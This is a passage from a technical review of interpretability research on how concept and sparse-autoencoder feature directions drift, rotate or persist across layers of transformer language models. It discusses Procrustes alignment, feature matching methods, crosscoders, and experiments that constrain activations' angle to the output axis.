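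The random groups also help with shared noise. Gangloff used the same texts at every layer and reports a split-half reliability of about 0.70 for a concept vector in the middle layers. If this is the cosine between vectors from two halves of a concept's texts, the noise formula from the previous section gives a maximum cosine of about 0.82 between vectors from two independent full sets. The measured cosines of 0.88 to 0.90 exceed this maximum, which is possible only because both layers share the same sampling noise.

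Even so, the noise probably does not distort the rate of drift much. By this estimate, noise makes up about 18 percent of a concept vector's squared length. The vectors for the random groups are essentially all noise, and their cosines across layers are the same as those of the concept vectors. If the noise turns at the same rate as the whole vector, the part that represents the concept must turn at that rate too. If each layer's vector were computed from new texts, the measured cosine would drop to about 0.82 × 0.89 = 0.73, but the concept's direction would still have turned by only about 27 degrees.

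### Relations among concepts

Gangloff next computed the similarity between every pair of concepts at one layer, did the same at another layer, and correlated the two sets of numbers. This method, representational similarity analysis, ignores the vectors' absolute directions, as does the centred kernel alignment of Claude's token directions. Across the plateau, the correlation was 0.98 to 0.99, far higher than the cosine between any one concept's vectors at different layers.

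A study of emotions helps interpret these numbers. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) built vectors for 171 emotions in Gemma 2 27B from 205,200 short stories. Hollowell compared the relations among the vectors at each of the 46 layers with those at layer 31, and counted how many of each emotion's ten nearest neighbours were the same at both layers.

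| Layers | Similarity of relations to layer 31 | Shared neighbours, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 0.887 | 6.9 |
| 12–21 | 0.898 | 7.1 |
| 22–26 | 0.978 | 8.8 |
| 27–34 | 0.999 | 9.8 |
| 35–40 | 0.998 | 9.6 |
| 41–45 | 0.949 | 8.5 |

About seven of an emotion's ten nearest neighbours stay the same at a score of 0.89, and roughly nine do at scores of 0.98 and above. If the scale is similar for mathematical concepts, the relations Gangloff measured are very stable, though not identical.

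The relations may be stable because they come from the texts. Hollowell also built emotion vectors from Gemma's embedding table alone, by averaging each story's starting token vectors. The relations among these vectors already scored 0.882 against layer 31, almost the same score as in the first 12 layers. The main thing missing from the embeddings was arousal, the difference between calm and agitated emotions. Its correlation with human ratings rose from 0.18 in the embeddings to 0.67 at layer 31, so the network seems to build this part of the structure itself.

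Gangloff found that vectors for mathematical structures with closely related definitions are more similar, but that word statistics show the same pattern. After controlling for word statistics, Gangloff found that similarity no longer fell with the distance between definitions. Texts about rings and fields share many words, which could keep their vectors close at every layer. Stable relations between vectors are therefore good evidence that similar texts have similar vectors at each layer, but weaker evidence that the layers preserve the model's own conceptual structure.

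Stability across layers also depends on the kind of input. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) tested three models that process both text and images. It found that when the emotion vectors came from stories, the relations among six emotions had a similarity of at least 0.89 between all sampled layers. The relations among vectors from photographs of faces were stable only within certain ranges of layers.

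### Fitting one rotation to many concepts

If the angles among a set of vectors are the same at two layers and their lengths have not changed, some orthogonal map carries the first set exactly onto the second. An orthogonal map is a rotation, possibly combined with a mirror reflection. To find the best one when the match is imperfect, one writes the concept vectors at the two layers as the rows of matrices X and Y and looks for the orthogonal matrix R that minimises

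‖XR − Y‖²

the sum of the squared distances between the predicted and actual vectors. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes this method, orthogonal Procrustes analysis, which researchers first used in language processing to align tables of word vectors. It has an exact solution. The singular value decomposition writes XᵀY as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal, and the best map is R = UVᵀ.

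In two dimensions, a rotation is a single angle. The table gives invented directions for four concepts, with "ring" kept out of the fit.

| Concept | Angle at layer 10 | Angle at layer 14 | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 0° | 30° | 30° |
| Graph | 90° | 125° | 35° |
| Metric space | 200° | 240° | 40° |
| Ring (held out) | 20° | 58° | 38° |

For unit vectors, the best rotation for the first three concepts is 35 degrees. Applying it to "ring" gives a predicted direction of 55 degrees, which is 3 degrees from the actual direction (cosine 0.999). Assuming that "ring" had not moved gives an error of 38 degrees (cosine 0.79). If "ring" had instead turned 20 degrees the other way, the fitted rotation would have been off by 55 degrees, compared with 20 degrees for assuming no movement.

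Held-out concepts are essential because a rotation in a large space is flexible enough to fit many different pairings of vectors. In the 3,584 dimensions of R1-Qwen-7B, a rotation has about 6.4 million adjustable numbers, while 150 concept vectors contain only about half a million. If all the vectors within each layer were at right angles to one another, one rotation would map "group" at layer 10 to "group" at layer 14, and another would map it just as exactly to "tree".

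Gangloff fitted the map on 75 percent of the concepts and used it to predict the vectors of the remaining 25 percent. The table gives the cosine between predicted and actual vectors, as a range across the four models.

| Distance between layers | No map | Fitted orthogonal map |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.87–0.96 | 0.94–0.98 |
| Four layers | 0.58–0.79 | 0.79–0.91 |

The map reduced the error in every model. Over four layers, the error fell from 38–55 degrees to 24–38 degrees. Gangloff reasonably concludes that much of the drift is one shared transformation.

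The prediction can work only if the held-out concepts overlap with the fitted ones, since the fit contains no information about a direction at right angles to all the fitted concepts. A separate test found such overlap: two or three randomly chosen concepts accounted for 12 to 17 percent of the squared length of a structure's vector. Some of the remaining prediction error may come from the part of a held-out vector that the fitted concepts do not cover, and some from changes specific to one concept.

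Shared noise could make the map look better than it is. The vectors at both layers come from the same texts, so the accidental part of a held-out vector also persists, and a map that describes how activations change in general would predict some of it. Gangloff raises this problem for both the map and the stability of the relations. Building the vectors at one layer from half of the texts and at the other layer from the other half would remove the problem.

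Another open question is whether a map that can stretch the space does better than a rotation. Evidence from separate models suggests the difference may be modest. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* transferred steering vectors between language models and between image models, and a rotation recovered 81 to 92 percent of the steering effect of the best linear map.

A shared rotation does not settle whether a probe from an earlier layer would still work, because Gangloff's cosines cannot distinguish addition from replacement.

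### Earlier maps between layers

Earlier work also fitted linear maps between layers, but it fitted them to individual activations and did not require them to be rotations. In *Jump to Conclusions*, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) fitted such maps to skip layers and save computation. They used linear regression to predict the later activation from the earlier one for every pair of layers in a 48-layer GPT-2 and a 24-layer BERT, a model that fills in missing words. They fitted each map on 9,000 Wikipedia sentences and tested it on 3,000 others.

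The fitted maps were more accurate than assuming no change between layers throughout both models. In BERT, that assumption failed completely between most layers. The mapped activations also gave better predictions. In GPT-2, up to layer 44, their top token matched the model's final choice over 20 percentage points more often than the top token from unmapped activations. Like the tuned lens, these maps can predict later computation as well as change coordinates, so their success does not show how concept directions move.

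Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, measured how well the best linear map A predicts one layer's activations from those of the layer before. Their score is

1 − min ‖XA − Y‖²

where the minimum is over all matrices A, and X and Y are the centred activations, each scaled to a total squared length of 1. In models including GPT-2, Llama, OPT and BLOOM, the score was about 0.99.

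Most of this comes from the skip connection. If a layer's output is a tenth as long as the stream and at right angles to it, predicting that the layer changes nothing gives a score of 0.99. When Razzhigaev and colleagues subtracted the earlier activation and tried to predict only what the layer had added, the score was considerably lower. *MLLM-Microscope* (2026) still uses both versions of the score to study models that process images.

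A concept's direction can change quickly even when the score is 0.99, because a concept vector is a small difference between large activations. Suppose that activations have length 100 and a concept vector has length 4. A layer then adds a vector of length 10 to each activation. The vectors added to texts with and without the concept differ by a vector of length 2, at right angles to the original concept vector. The activations turn by at most about 6 degrees, while the concept vector turns by about 27.

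More recent work uses rotations to separate changes of coordinates from computation. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) rotates each layer's activations to match a later layer's as closely as possible, then treats the remaining difference as progress in the model's reasoning. This method assumes that rotations are never part of the reasoning, which the fit cannot establish.

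### Directions for risk-taking

Steering directions can turn much faster across layers than Gangloff's concept vectors. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), Kocielnik and colleagues built directions for risk-taking with nine methods, including instructions to gamble, descriptions of thrill-seekers and the model's own choices in a card game. As mentioned in the previous section, most of these directions had a cosine of about 0.5 with their own version two layers away. At Gangloff's rate, the cosine would be roughly 0.79.

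Despite this, Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the relations among the directions persist across depth. Directions built from the model's choices were almost perpendicular to those built from personality descriptions at every depth they examined. Across all pairs of methods, the types of method compared explained 60 percent of the variation in cosines, while depth explained only 4.5 percent.

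But near-perpendicularity is weak evidence of stable relations, because unrelated directions would also be nearly perpendicular. The relations between similar methods did change. Cosines among the directions that affect how the model describes itself rose steeply between about a quarter and half of the way through the network, then levelled off. A rotation shared by all the directions would have left these cosines unchanged, so the directions must also have changed in some other way in those layers.

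The persona direction turned much more slowly than the others. The researchers computed it by giving the model a bold or cautious personality and averaging its activations over the responses it wrote, whereas they used a single token per prompt for most of the others. Averaging over many tokens could make a direction more stable by removing whatever is specific to one position, but the personality descriptions were also different, so the cause is unclear. Gangloff's vectors also came from single tokens. Averaging over all the tokens of each text raised their AUROC to between 0.95 and 0.97, but Gangloff did not test whether it also slowed the drift.

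### Three blocks of layers

In all four of Gangloff's models, the cosines between a concept's vectors at different layers fell into three blocks, with boundaries at about 25 and 70 percent of the depth. A concept's direction was more similar between two layers in the same block than between two layers in different blocks. The boundaries were near layers 7 and 20 in R1-Qwen-7B and near layers 16 and 45 in R1-Qwen-32B.

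The first boundary is near the layer where the AUROC reaches its plateau, so the concept vectors may still be forming in the early block. The second boundary is inside the plateau, where the relations among concepts barely change. The directions apparently turn more than usual there but keep their arrangement relative to one another.

Other methods have produced similar divisions. The Jacobian lens in Claude and the tuned lenses of Lombardo and colleagues both separated a long middle phase from shorter early and late ones. *CAST* (2025) used centred kernel alignment on whole activations and also reports three groups of layers. The agreement is only approximate and has exceptions. The main change in Hollowell's emotion vectors came at layers 22 to 26 of 46, around the middle of the model.

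### Reading and writing mathematical concepts

Gangloff treats the concept vector as a reading direction and compares it with a writing direction, the direction that, according to the Jacobian lens, most raises the score of the concept's name. For mathematical concepts, the two are nearly perpendicular. The median cosine between them was 0.02 at layer 16 of R1-Qwen-7B and 0.01 at layer 36 of R1-Qwen-32B. These values are about the size expected for unrelated directions, although more of the individual cosines were positive than chance would produce.

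For 48 emotions, with vectors built in the same way, the average cosines were 0.06 and 0.09. These are several times larger but still correspond to angles of 85 to 87 degrees. The difference is clearer in a test of whether a concept's vector is closer to the writing direction of its own name than to that of any of 11 other concepts. The table gives the share of concepts that passed this test in the 64-layer R1-Qwen-32B. It includes only concepts whose names are a single token, and chance is 0.08.

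| Group | Layer 20 | Layer 40 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Mathematical concepts | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.82 |

Steering shows the same contrast. When Gangloff added an emotion's vector to the activations and ranked all tokens by how much their probability rose, the emotion's name had a median rank between 20 and 60. For mathematical concepts whose names have no everyday meaning, the median rank was between 1,500 and 29,000. A concept vector whose cosine with the writing direction is 0.01 to 0.02 would have to be 50 to 100 times as strong as that direction to raise the name's score equally, and the text becomes incoherent at much lower strengths.

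Gangloff suggests that an emotion affects the tone of most words in a text, while the next word in a mathematical text is often a connecting word such as "then", which depends little on the concept. The last token's activation would therefore favour the concept's name less strongly. This explanation is plausible but untested.

In principle, reading and writing directions can be almost perpendicular. For example, the vectors (1, 10) and (1, 0) have a cosine of only about 0.1, but their dot product is 1, so adding the first raises the score along the second by 1. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves a general version of this and shows that the two directions must be close if both vectors have lengths near 1.

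The change with depth in the table also limits what a shared rotation can explain. Sadeghi and Becker note that an orthogonal map carries probes and steering vectors in the same way. If one rotation had carried both the concept vectors and the writing directions from layer 40 to layer 60, all the cosines between them, and therefore the shares in the table, would have stayed the same. Instead, the share for mathematical concepts rose from 0.27 to 0.82. Only 15 of these concepts have single-token names, but the larger groups that include longer names show a similar rise. The two kinds of direction must therefore turn differently between these layers, and a map fitted only to concept vectors would not reliably convert a writing direction from one layer to another.

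## Matching sparse autoencoder features from layer to layer

Most of the tests so far follow concepts that researchers chose in advance and illustrated with texts. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on a model's activations, finds thousands of directions in a layer without labelled concepts. Researchers can then count how many of these directions reappear in the next layer, though the count depends heavily on what they treat as the same feature.

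### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

The autoencoder turns an activation h into a much longer list of numbers f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

f = ReLU(Eh + b)

ĥ = Vf + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices E and V and the offsets b and c so that ĥ stays close to h while only a few entries of f are active. Each entry of f is a feature. Google's autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B represent the 2,304 numbers of each activation with 16,384 features, of which roughly 60 to 140 are active on an average token.

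Each feature has a reading direction, its row in E, because the dot product of that row with h determines how active the feature is. Its column in V, the decoder direction, serves as its writing direction, because the feature adds a multiple of that column to the rebuilt activation. If only two features are active, "French" at 4 and "panic" at 2, the rebuilt activation is four times the "French" column plus twice the "panic" column, plus c. A language model names the features afterwards by reading the texts on which each is most active and writing a short explanation. The website Neuronpedia publishes many of these explanations.

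Researchers usually train a separate autoencoder on each layer. The order of the features is arbitrary, so feature 500 at layer 10 has no special connection to feature 500 at layer 11. To link features across layers, researchers can match them after training or train a single autoencoder on several layers. The table shows how each approach would treat a concept whose direction turns by 90 degrees between two layers.

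| Approach | What counts as the same feature | How the turning concept would appear |
|---|---|---|
| Separate autoencoders, matched by activity | Activity on the same tokens | One feature that persists |
| Separate autoencoders, matched by direction | Similar decoder directions | One feature vanishes and another appears |
| One autoencoder for all layers | The same decoder direction | Two different features |
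| Crosscoder | Shared activity, with a separate decoder direction for each layer | One feature with two directions |

### Features that are active on the same tokens

In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) matched features between adjacent layers of the 12-layer GPT-2 small by comparing their activity on 10 million tokens. They counted a feature as passed on if its activity correlated at 0.95 or higher with that of some feature in the next layer. At each layer, more than half of the features had no such match, and in later layers this rose to 80 percent. They followed one feature that did persist, a feature for panic, from layer 0 to layer 5, and its correlation with its successor was between 0.96 and 0.99 at each step.

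A threshold of 0.95 is strict, partly because two autoencoders can divide the same concept differently. Suppose 10 percent of tokens are French and a single feature at layer 10 is active on exactly those tokens. The autoencoder for layer 11 has one feature for French news and another for French recipes, each active on half of the French tokens. The old feature's correlation with either new one is only 0.69, so it counts as having vanished. Matching by decoder direction has the same problem. If the old direction is (1, 0) and the new ones are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), both cosines are 0.8, even though the average direction for French has not changed.

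Balcells and colleagues checked whether features that disappeared from one layer to the next remained in the next layer's reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. They found no sign of this and suggest that the features may have split or merged. But the old direction could still carry the concept, because if other features correctly rebuild the component along that direction, it won't appear in the error either. Scoring the next layer's full activations along the old direction would be a better test.

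Some features seem to be new combinations of earlier ones. A layer 2 feature for Estonia was active almost only when two layer 1 features were both active, one for the Baltic region and one for place names.

### Features that point the same way

In *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024), Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov matched features in Gemma 2 2B using only the autoencoders' weights. They paired the features of two layers one to one to minimize the total squared distance between the paired weights. Before pairing the features, they multiplied each decoder direction by its feature's activation threshold, because these thresholds grow with the length of the residual-stream vectors.

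One-to-one pairing gives every feature a partner, even if the match is poor, so a language model judged whether the two features' explanations meant the same thing in a sample of pairs. Almost none did before layer 10, but the share rose after that, and features from layers 10, 12 and 20 kept recognisably similar partners for about five layers. If a direction turned at the same rate as Gangloff's concept vectors, its cosine with its starting direction would be about 0.56 after five layers.

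The failure in early layers may be due more to the autoencoders than to Gemma. The layer 2 autoencoder averages 141 active features per token and the layer 3 autoencoder averages 59, which leaves many features without an exact counterpart. When Balagansky and colleagues chose autoencoders with more similar numbers of active features, the matches predicted the next layer's activations considerably better.

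They also used the matches to skip a layer, by giving each feature's activity to its matched feature in the next layer and rebuilding that layer's activation from the matched features' decoder directions. From layer 10 onwards, this did little damage to the model's predictions. At layer 20, however, passing on the earlier layer's rebuilt activation unchanged did even less damage. The experiment therefore shows that one layer changes the stream only slightly, but not that the matches captured how the directions turn.

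Matching the decoder directions alone worked about as well as using all the weights, but matching the reading directions alone worked poorly. This fits the earlier finding that a probe's weights also depend on the other signals it has to cancel, which can change from layer to layer.

In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) matched features backwards through the layers, without the one-to-one rule. For each feature in Gemma's residual stream, they found the closest decoder direction in the previous layer's stream, in the attention output and in the feed-forward output. A feature that closely matches only the previous stream has probably been carried over, while one that matches only the attention or feed-forward output is probably new. If it matches both the previous stream and one of these outputs, the block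 has probably modified an existing feature. If it matches none of them, the method does not explain where it came from.

They then checked which of these predecessors were active on the same token. The origins of many features were unclear up to about layer 5. The share of features with each origin was fairly stable from layer 6 to layer 15, and from layer 16 onwards a growing share came only from the previous residual stream. After layer 18, fewer came from the feed-forward block alone. Removing the closest predecessor switched the later feature off more often than removing a random one of the five closest, so the matches also had some causal meaning.

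### What matching by direction misses

A search for similar directions finds only features that have kept their direction. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) looked for causal links between features whether or not their directions were similar. They considered combinations of three features in Pythia-160M: one in the residual stream after layer 7, one in layer 8's feed-forward output and one in the residual stream after layer 8. They removed the feed-forward feature's contribution and called the link strong if the last feature changed by at least two of its standard deviations.

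In 88.0 percent of the 38,125 strong links, the final feature had a cosine below 0.7 with each of the other two features. Matching features by direction would have missed 62.1 percent of the links even with a cutoff of 0.4. In a partial test on Gemma 3 4B, both cosines were below 0.7 in 53.6 percent of the strong links. Strong links were still more common where cosines were high. In Pythia, when the feed-forward feature had a cosine of at least 0.7 with the final feature, 70.2 percent of combinations were strong links, compared with 14.5 percent of all combinations.

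These figures do not mean that 88 percent of features changed direction, because a causal link can connect different concepts, as when a feature for the Baltic region helps to activate one for Estonia. Rare features may also meet the criterion for a strong link too easily. A feature with activity 10 on one token in 1,000, and zero otherwise, has a standard deviation of about 0.32 over all tokens. If the standard deviations were computed over all tokens, a 6 percent drop in that feature's activity would count as strong.

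Differences between autoencoder training runs also cause missed matches. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that layers 1 and 5 of one model had low similarity with one set of autoencoders and medium to high similarity with another. Matching the features of two autoencoders trained on the same layer from different random starting points would give a noise ceiling. If only 60 percent of their features matched, a 60 percent match between neighbouring layers would not be evidence that the model had changed anything.

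### One autoencoder for all layers

Training a single autoencoder on activations from every layer avoids differences between training runs. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) did this for eight models, including five Pythia models, treating the activation at each layer as a separate training example. Each feature therefore has one fixed direction for the whole model. They expected features to become active at some layer and stay active in later layers.

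Instead, on an example prompt, most features were active at only one layer, and this layer varied from token to token. The paper measures this with the variance of the layer number, weighted by the feature's activity. If a feature is active only at layer 2 on one token and only at layer 6 on another, the variance is 0 for each token but 4 for both together. If the feature were equally active at layers 2 to 6 on both tokens, the variance would be 2 for each token and for both together.

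Over 10 million tokens, the variance in the layer at which a single feature was active averaged 54 to 88 percent of the total variance over all features, and it tended to be higher in larger models. So the same direction is used at many depths. For a single token, the variance was only about 1 to 10 percent of the feature's variance over many tokens.

In deep models, the second figure is still consistent with some persistence across layers. If activity is spread evenly over 24 layers, the total variance is 48. The variance for one feature is 80 percent of that, or about 38, and the variance for that feature on one token is 5 percent of 38, or about 1.9. A feature that is equally active at five consecutive layers has about the same variance. The average could also combine many features that last for one layer with a few that last much longer.

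A feature can also switch off even though its component in the stream doesn't change. The autoencoder standardises each activation and keeps only the 32 most active features. In the earlier addition example, standardisation would shrink the old component to a third of its original size over ten layers, so its feature might drop out of the top 32.

To allow for drift, Lawson and colleagues applied tuned-lens maps to the activations of three Pythia models before training the autoencoder. They expected this to make features active at more layers. For a single token, a feature's spread across layers increased as a share of its spread over many tokens, but the spread over many tokens fell to between 37 and 41 percent of the total. The increase for single tokens was modest, but it is what one would expect if the maps had undone some of the drift. However, the maps convert activations to the output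 format and may also predict later computation, so they are a poor test of whether a shared rotation explains the drift.

If a concept's direction turns gradually, the autoencoder might represent it with a series of similar features, one for each stage, but this seems uncommon. The average cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour was only 0.18 to 0.28, depending on the model. One feature could still represent a concept for a few layers before another with a very different direction replaces it.

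### Crosscoders

A crosscoder lets one feature have a different direction at every layer. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trained one at Anthropic on all layers of an 18-layer model. It computes a single list of features from the activations at all layers together and uses that list to rebuild each layer:

f = ReLU(E(1)h(1) + … + E(18)h(18) + b)

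ĥ(l) = V(l)f + c(l)

Each crosscoder feature has one activity per token, but its column in V(l) can change in length and direction from layer to layer. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder reconstructed the activations substantially better than separate autoencoders did, so the layers evidently share a lot of structure.

Most features were strongest at one layer and faded on either side, often gradually. Their decoder directions were much more similar across layers than chance would predict, but they drifted substantially, even at layers where the feature was still strong. Some features barely changed direction, while one lasted through the whole model with a rapidly changing direction. Lindsey and colleagues describe the work as preliminary and base these observations on plots of individual features, including 36 chosen at random.

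They conclude that the skip connection does not simply relay these features. In a related experiment, they compared the residual stream before a feed-forward block with the block's output. Features present in both had only weakly related decoder directions, which suggests that the block often passes a feature on "along a different axis". But unless the block also cancels the old component, the concept is present along both axes, which is drift by addition.

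The crosscoder's decoder directions don't show whether later layers add to a feature's earlier direction or replace it. For a feature that is either on or off and unrelated to all the others, the decoder column that best reconstructs layer l is the difference of means D(l), apart from some shrinkage caused by the penalty on active features. D(l) includes whatever later layers have added to texts with that feature. If a model regularly computes "Paris" from "France", the decoder direction of a "France" feature in late layers will include some of the "Paris" direction.

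Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of four models and measured how many layers each feature spans, on a scale from 1 to 8. The average was above 7 when they used the lengths of the decoder columns, but only about 2 when they set one layer's activations to zero at a time and measured the effect on the feature's activity. So the crosscoder detects a typical feature from about two layers, and the feature's decoder columns at the other six show what usually accompanies it there. The concept may still be present in those six, because reading two layers is enough if all eight hold the same information.

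### Single words and abstract concepts

Features that represent particular words may keep their direction best. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that are active on one word, such as "triangle" or "Manhattan", and its variants. They looked for each feature's closest decoder direction in the next layer and required a cosine of at least 0.3 for a match.

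In GPT-2 small, 86.8 percent of layer 0 features had no match in layer 1. Only 16.0 percent had no match from layer 1 to layer 2, and 60 to 70 percent of features persisted at each later step. In Gemma 2 2B, 82.8 percent had no match at the first step and 51.9 percent at the second, but fewer than 5 percent had none in later layers. Cho and colleagues say that so many early features go unmatched because layer 0 represents each token's identity before attention brings in context.

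With a cutoff of 0.3, a feature can change direction considerably and still count as persisting. Balcells and colleagues used the same family of GPT-2 autoencoders and reported that more than half of the features disappear at every layer. The first result mainly reflects a loose criterion for direction, and the second a strict criterion for activity.

Single-word features in layer 0 had closer matches in layer 1 than other features did. Their similarity to their closest match was on average 10.7 standard deviations above that of random pairs, compared with 4.0 for the rest. Cho and colleagues then tested whether features with similar directions also have similar meanings, by comparing the explanations of matched features. In GPT-2, the explanations had an average similarity of 0.682 for pairs more than 50 standard deviations above chance, and 0.157 for pairs less than 5 above it. In Gemma,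 the averages were 0.61 and 0.32. The GPT-2 pairs more than 50 standard deviations above chance were mostly features for proper names such as "Cruz", "Matt" and "Scott", at layers 5 and 6.

It makes sense for a name to persist across layers because, like a number's value, it is available from its own token at the start, whereas the model has to compute an abstract concept first. The model may also need the name at any later point, for instance to repeat it.

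But there are several reasons not to conclude that abstract concepts drift more:

- The comparison group was every feature that did not qualify as a single-word feature. It includes many that respond to a mixture of unrelated things, so it is not a sample of abstract concepts.
- By the strict definition, 91 percent of GPT-2's single-word features are at layer 0, and only two each are at layers 5 and 6. The names found there must mostly be single-word features in a looser sense, unless there were very few strong pairs.
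- Explanations favour names. Two features for "Cruz" will get nearly the same description, but the explanations of the panic feature ranged from "instances of the word 'panic'" to words about urgency or crisis, even though its activity hardly changed between layers.

Demou and colleagues found almost the opposite. The crosscoder features that depended on many layers detected categories such as US states or words with negative emotion, and those that depended on one layer mostly detected digits or punctuation. These categories are broader than a single name but still tied to vocabulary. A crosscoder also lets a feature's direction change from layer to layer, so a category could last through many layers without keeping its direction, whereas a name lasts and keeps its direction.

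The choice of autoencoder affects even single-word features. Cho and colleagues deleted these features from the residual stream in Gemma 3 1B and applied the unembedding at the same layer. The word kept roughly its previous rank for 91 percent of the features from one type of autoencoder and 68 percent of those from another. A fairer comparison of names and abstract concepts would take both from the same autoencoder at a middle layer, match them by how often they are active, and score activations at later layers along their original directions.

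## Fixing a concept's direction by design or training

Measurements on trained models show that concept directions drift, but not whether the models need this drift. Drift could help a model compute, or training could produce it because nothing discourages it. Two experiments from 2026 set part of the geometry in advance and then checked how well the models worked. Oskin, whose 12-layer models showed the 29-degree turn per layer, controlled the angle between each layer's activations and the model's final prediction. Sandy Fraser, an independent researcher, trained a small transformer to represent "red" along one chosen coordinate.

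### The angle to the output axis

Oskin applies the logit lens to the vector that a block adds to the residual stream to get a score for every token. He then measures the angle between these scores and the model's final scores, and averages that angle over many positions. An angle of 0 degrees means the block alone would favour the same tokens as the whole model, and 90 degrees means its scores are unrelated to the final ones.

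The models are the size of GPT-2 small, with 125 million parameters and 768-dimensional vectors. Oskin trained nine on about 8.9 billion tokens of web text, changing only the random seed, and five were usable. In these five, the vectors that attention added were 75 to 96 degrees from the final prediction at every layer. The vectors that the feed-forward blocks added stayed near 85 degrees from it for most of the depth, then fell to about 55 degrees over the last four layers.

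A 90-degree angle between a block's scores and the final scores doesn't imply that the block's vector lies in a subspace that the unembedding discards, although Oskin describes such vectors that way. For example, if the final scores for three tokens are (2, −1, −1) and a block's scores are (0, 1, −1), the angle is 90 degrees, but the block still favours the second token over the third.

A concept's direction can change across layers while its angle to the output axis stays constant. For example, the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are both at right angles to (0, 0, 1), and also to each other. In Oskin's models, the concept directions turned from layer to layer but stayed about 90 degrees from the output axis.

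### Does the distance protect the prediction?

Oskin argues that concepts sit away from the output axis because attention would otherwise blur the prediction. Attention updates a token's vector by adding a weighted average of other vectors, called values, one for each token it reads. If the values contained next-token predictions, the average would mix the predictions for different positions. Values at right angles to the output axis could be averaged without blurring the prediction.

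To test this, Oskin rotated the values in the trained models towards the output axis and compared the damage with that from random rotations of the same size. Rotating towards the output axis raised prediction error 64 times as much as a random rotation at 10 degrees, and 84 times as much at 20 degrees. When each position kept its own rotated value instead of receiving an average, the ratios dropped to 1.05 and 1.14, so he attributes the damage entirely to the mixing.

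How much the control proves depends on the baseline, because a model without attention's averaging probably predicts badly even without a rotation. If removing the averaging raised the error by 5, and the two rotations added a further 0.64 and 0.01, the total increases would be 5.64 and 5.01. Their ratio would be only 1.13, even though one rotation added 64 times as much error as the other. Measuring each rotation's effect against a model that already lacks the averaging would avoid this problem. The later layers had also learned to work with values away from the output axis, so the test shows that these trained models depend on the arrangement but doesn't show that every model must depend on it.

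Feed-forward blocks do not mix tokens, yet in layers 1 to 7 their additions were at about the same angle to the output as attention's, averaging 84.5 and 84.9 degrees respectively. Oskin suggests that feed-forward blocks write in those directions because the content they work on is already there. That is plausible, but angles near 90 degrees may need no special explanation, since unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space tend to be nearly perpendicular. He acknowledges that the protective role is an inference from the rotation test.

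Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, offer a different explanation. The skip connection keeps carrying the current token's vector, while training rewards predicting the next token. In Gemma 2 2B, the logit lens mostly returned the current token in layers 0 to 6 and the next token or a similar word from layer 21, with little that was meaningful in between. They tried to reduce the conflict in 150-million-parameter models by multiplying the old vector by a number α before each layer's addition:

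h(l+1) = αh(l) + F(h(l))

When the model learned where to weaken the skip connection, accuracy on four test sets rose by 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points. This is weak support, because accuracy on one of them, LAMBADA, varied by 1.7 points among Oskin's five usable models, which differed only in their seeds. The model also weakened the connection mostly near the end of the network, which fits removing information about the current token before predicting the next one but doesn't explain the geometry of the middle layers. The two explanations are compatible, and neither requires a concept's direction to change.

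### Training every layer to point at the answer

If distance from the output were essential, models trained without it should perform worse. Oskin tested this with two penalties. One penalized differences between the logit lens's probabilities at every layer and the model's final probabilities. As he increased its weight, the angle in the middle layers fell from 75 to 15 degrees, and accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, fell from 0.271 to 0.142. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 19 to 28.

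The other penalty compared only the angle θ(l) at each layer with a target θ*(l):

(cos θ(l) − cos θ*(l))²

With a target of 0 degrees everywhere, the residual stream came within about 13 degrees of the output. The usable models still had a LAMBADA accuracy of 0.258 and a perplexity of 19.5, close to the ordinary models' 0.266 and 19.2. Most of the earlier drop in performance therefore came from the form of the penalty. Scores of (2, −1, −1) and (1, −0.5, −0.5) have the same direction, but they give the first token probabilities of 91 and 69 percent. Matching angles therefore doesn't force an early layer's prediction to be as certain as the last layer's, as matching probabilities does.

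The angle penalty had side effects that did not show up in the benchmarks. The feed-forward blocks together added 9,103 to the final answer's score, compared with 255 in the ordinary models, and attention subtracted 8,113. Oskin interprets this as attention cancelling the blur it would otherwise cause. The pattern could also be an easy way to meet an angle target. If a vector has an off-axis part of length 1, adding an on-axis part of length 4.3 brings it within 13 degrees of the axis, and the off-axis part can still carry concepts.

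Oskin also computed the effective number of dimensions, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λs are the variances along the activations' main axes. It is 2 for two equal variances and close to 1 if one variance is far larger than the other. The angle penalty reduced it from about 25 to 14 over the first seven layers. A model of this size can do well on these benchmarks with the activations at every layer pointing close to its answer, but a larger model or a harder test might need the lost dimensions.

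### One rotation in the middle of the network

Oskin next set an angle target of 90 degrees for the first six layers and 0 degrees for the last six. With the angle penalty alone, only two of eight runs finished, and one of those produced a model much worse than an ordinary one. In that run, activations collapsed to about two effective dimensions in the first four layers, which satisfies an angle target but leaves little capacity for computation.

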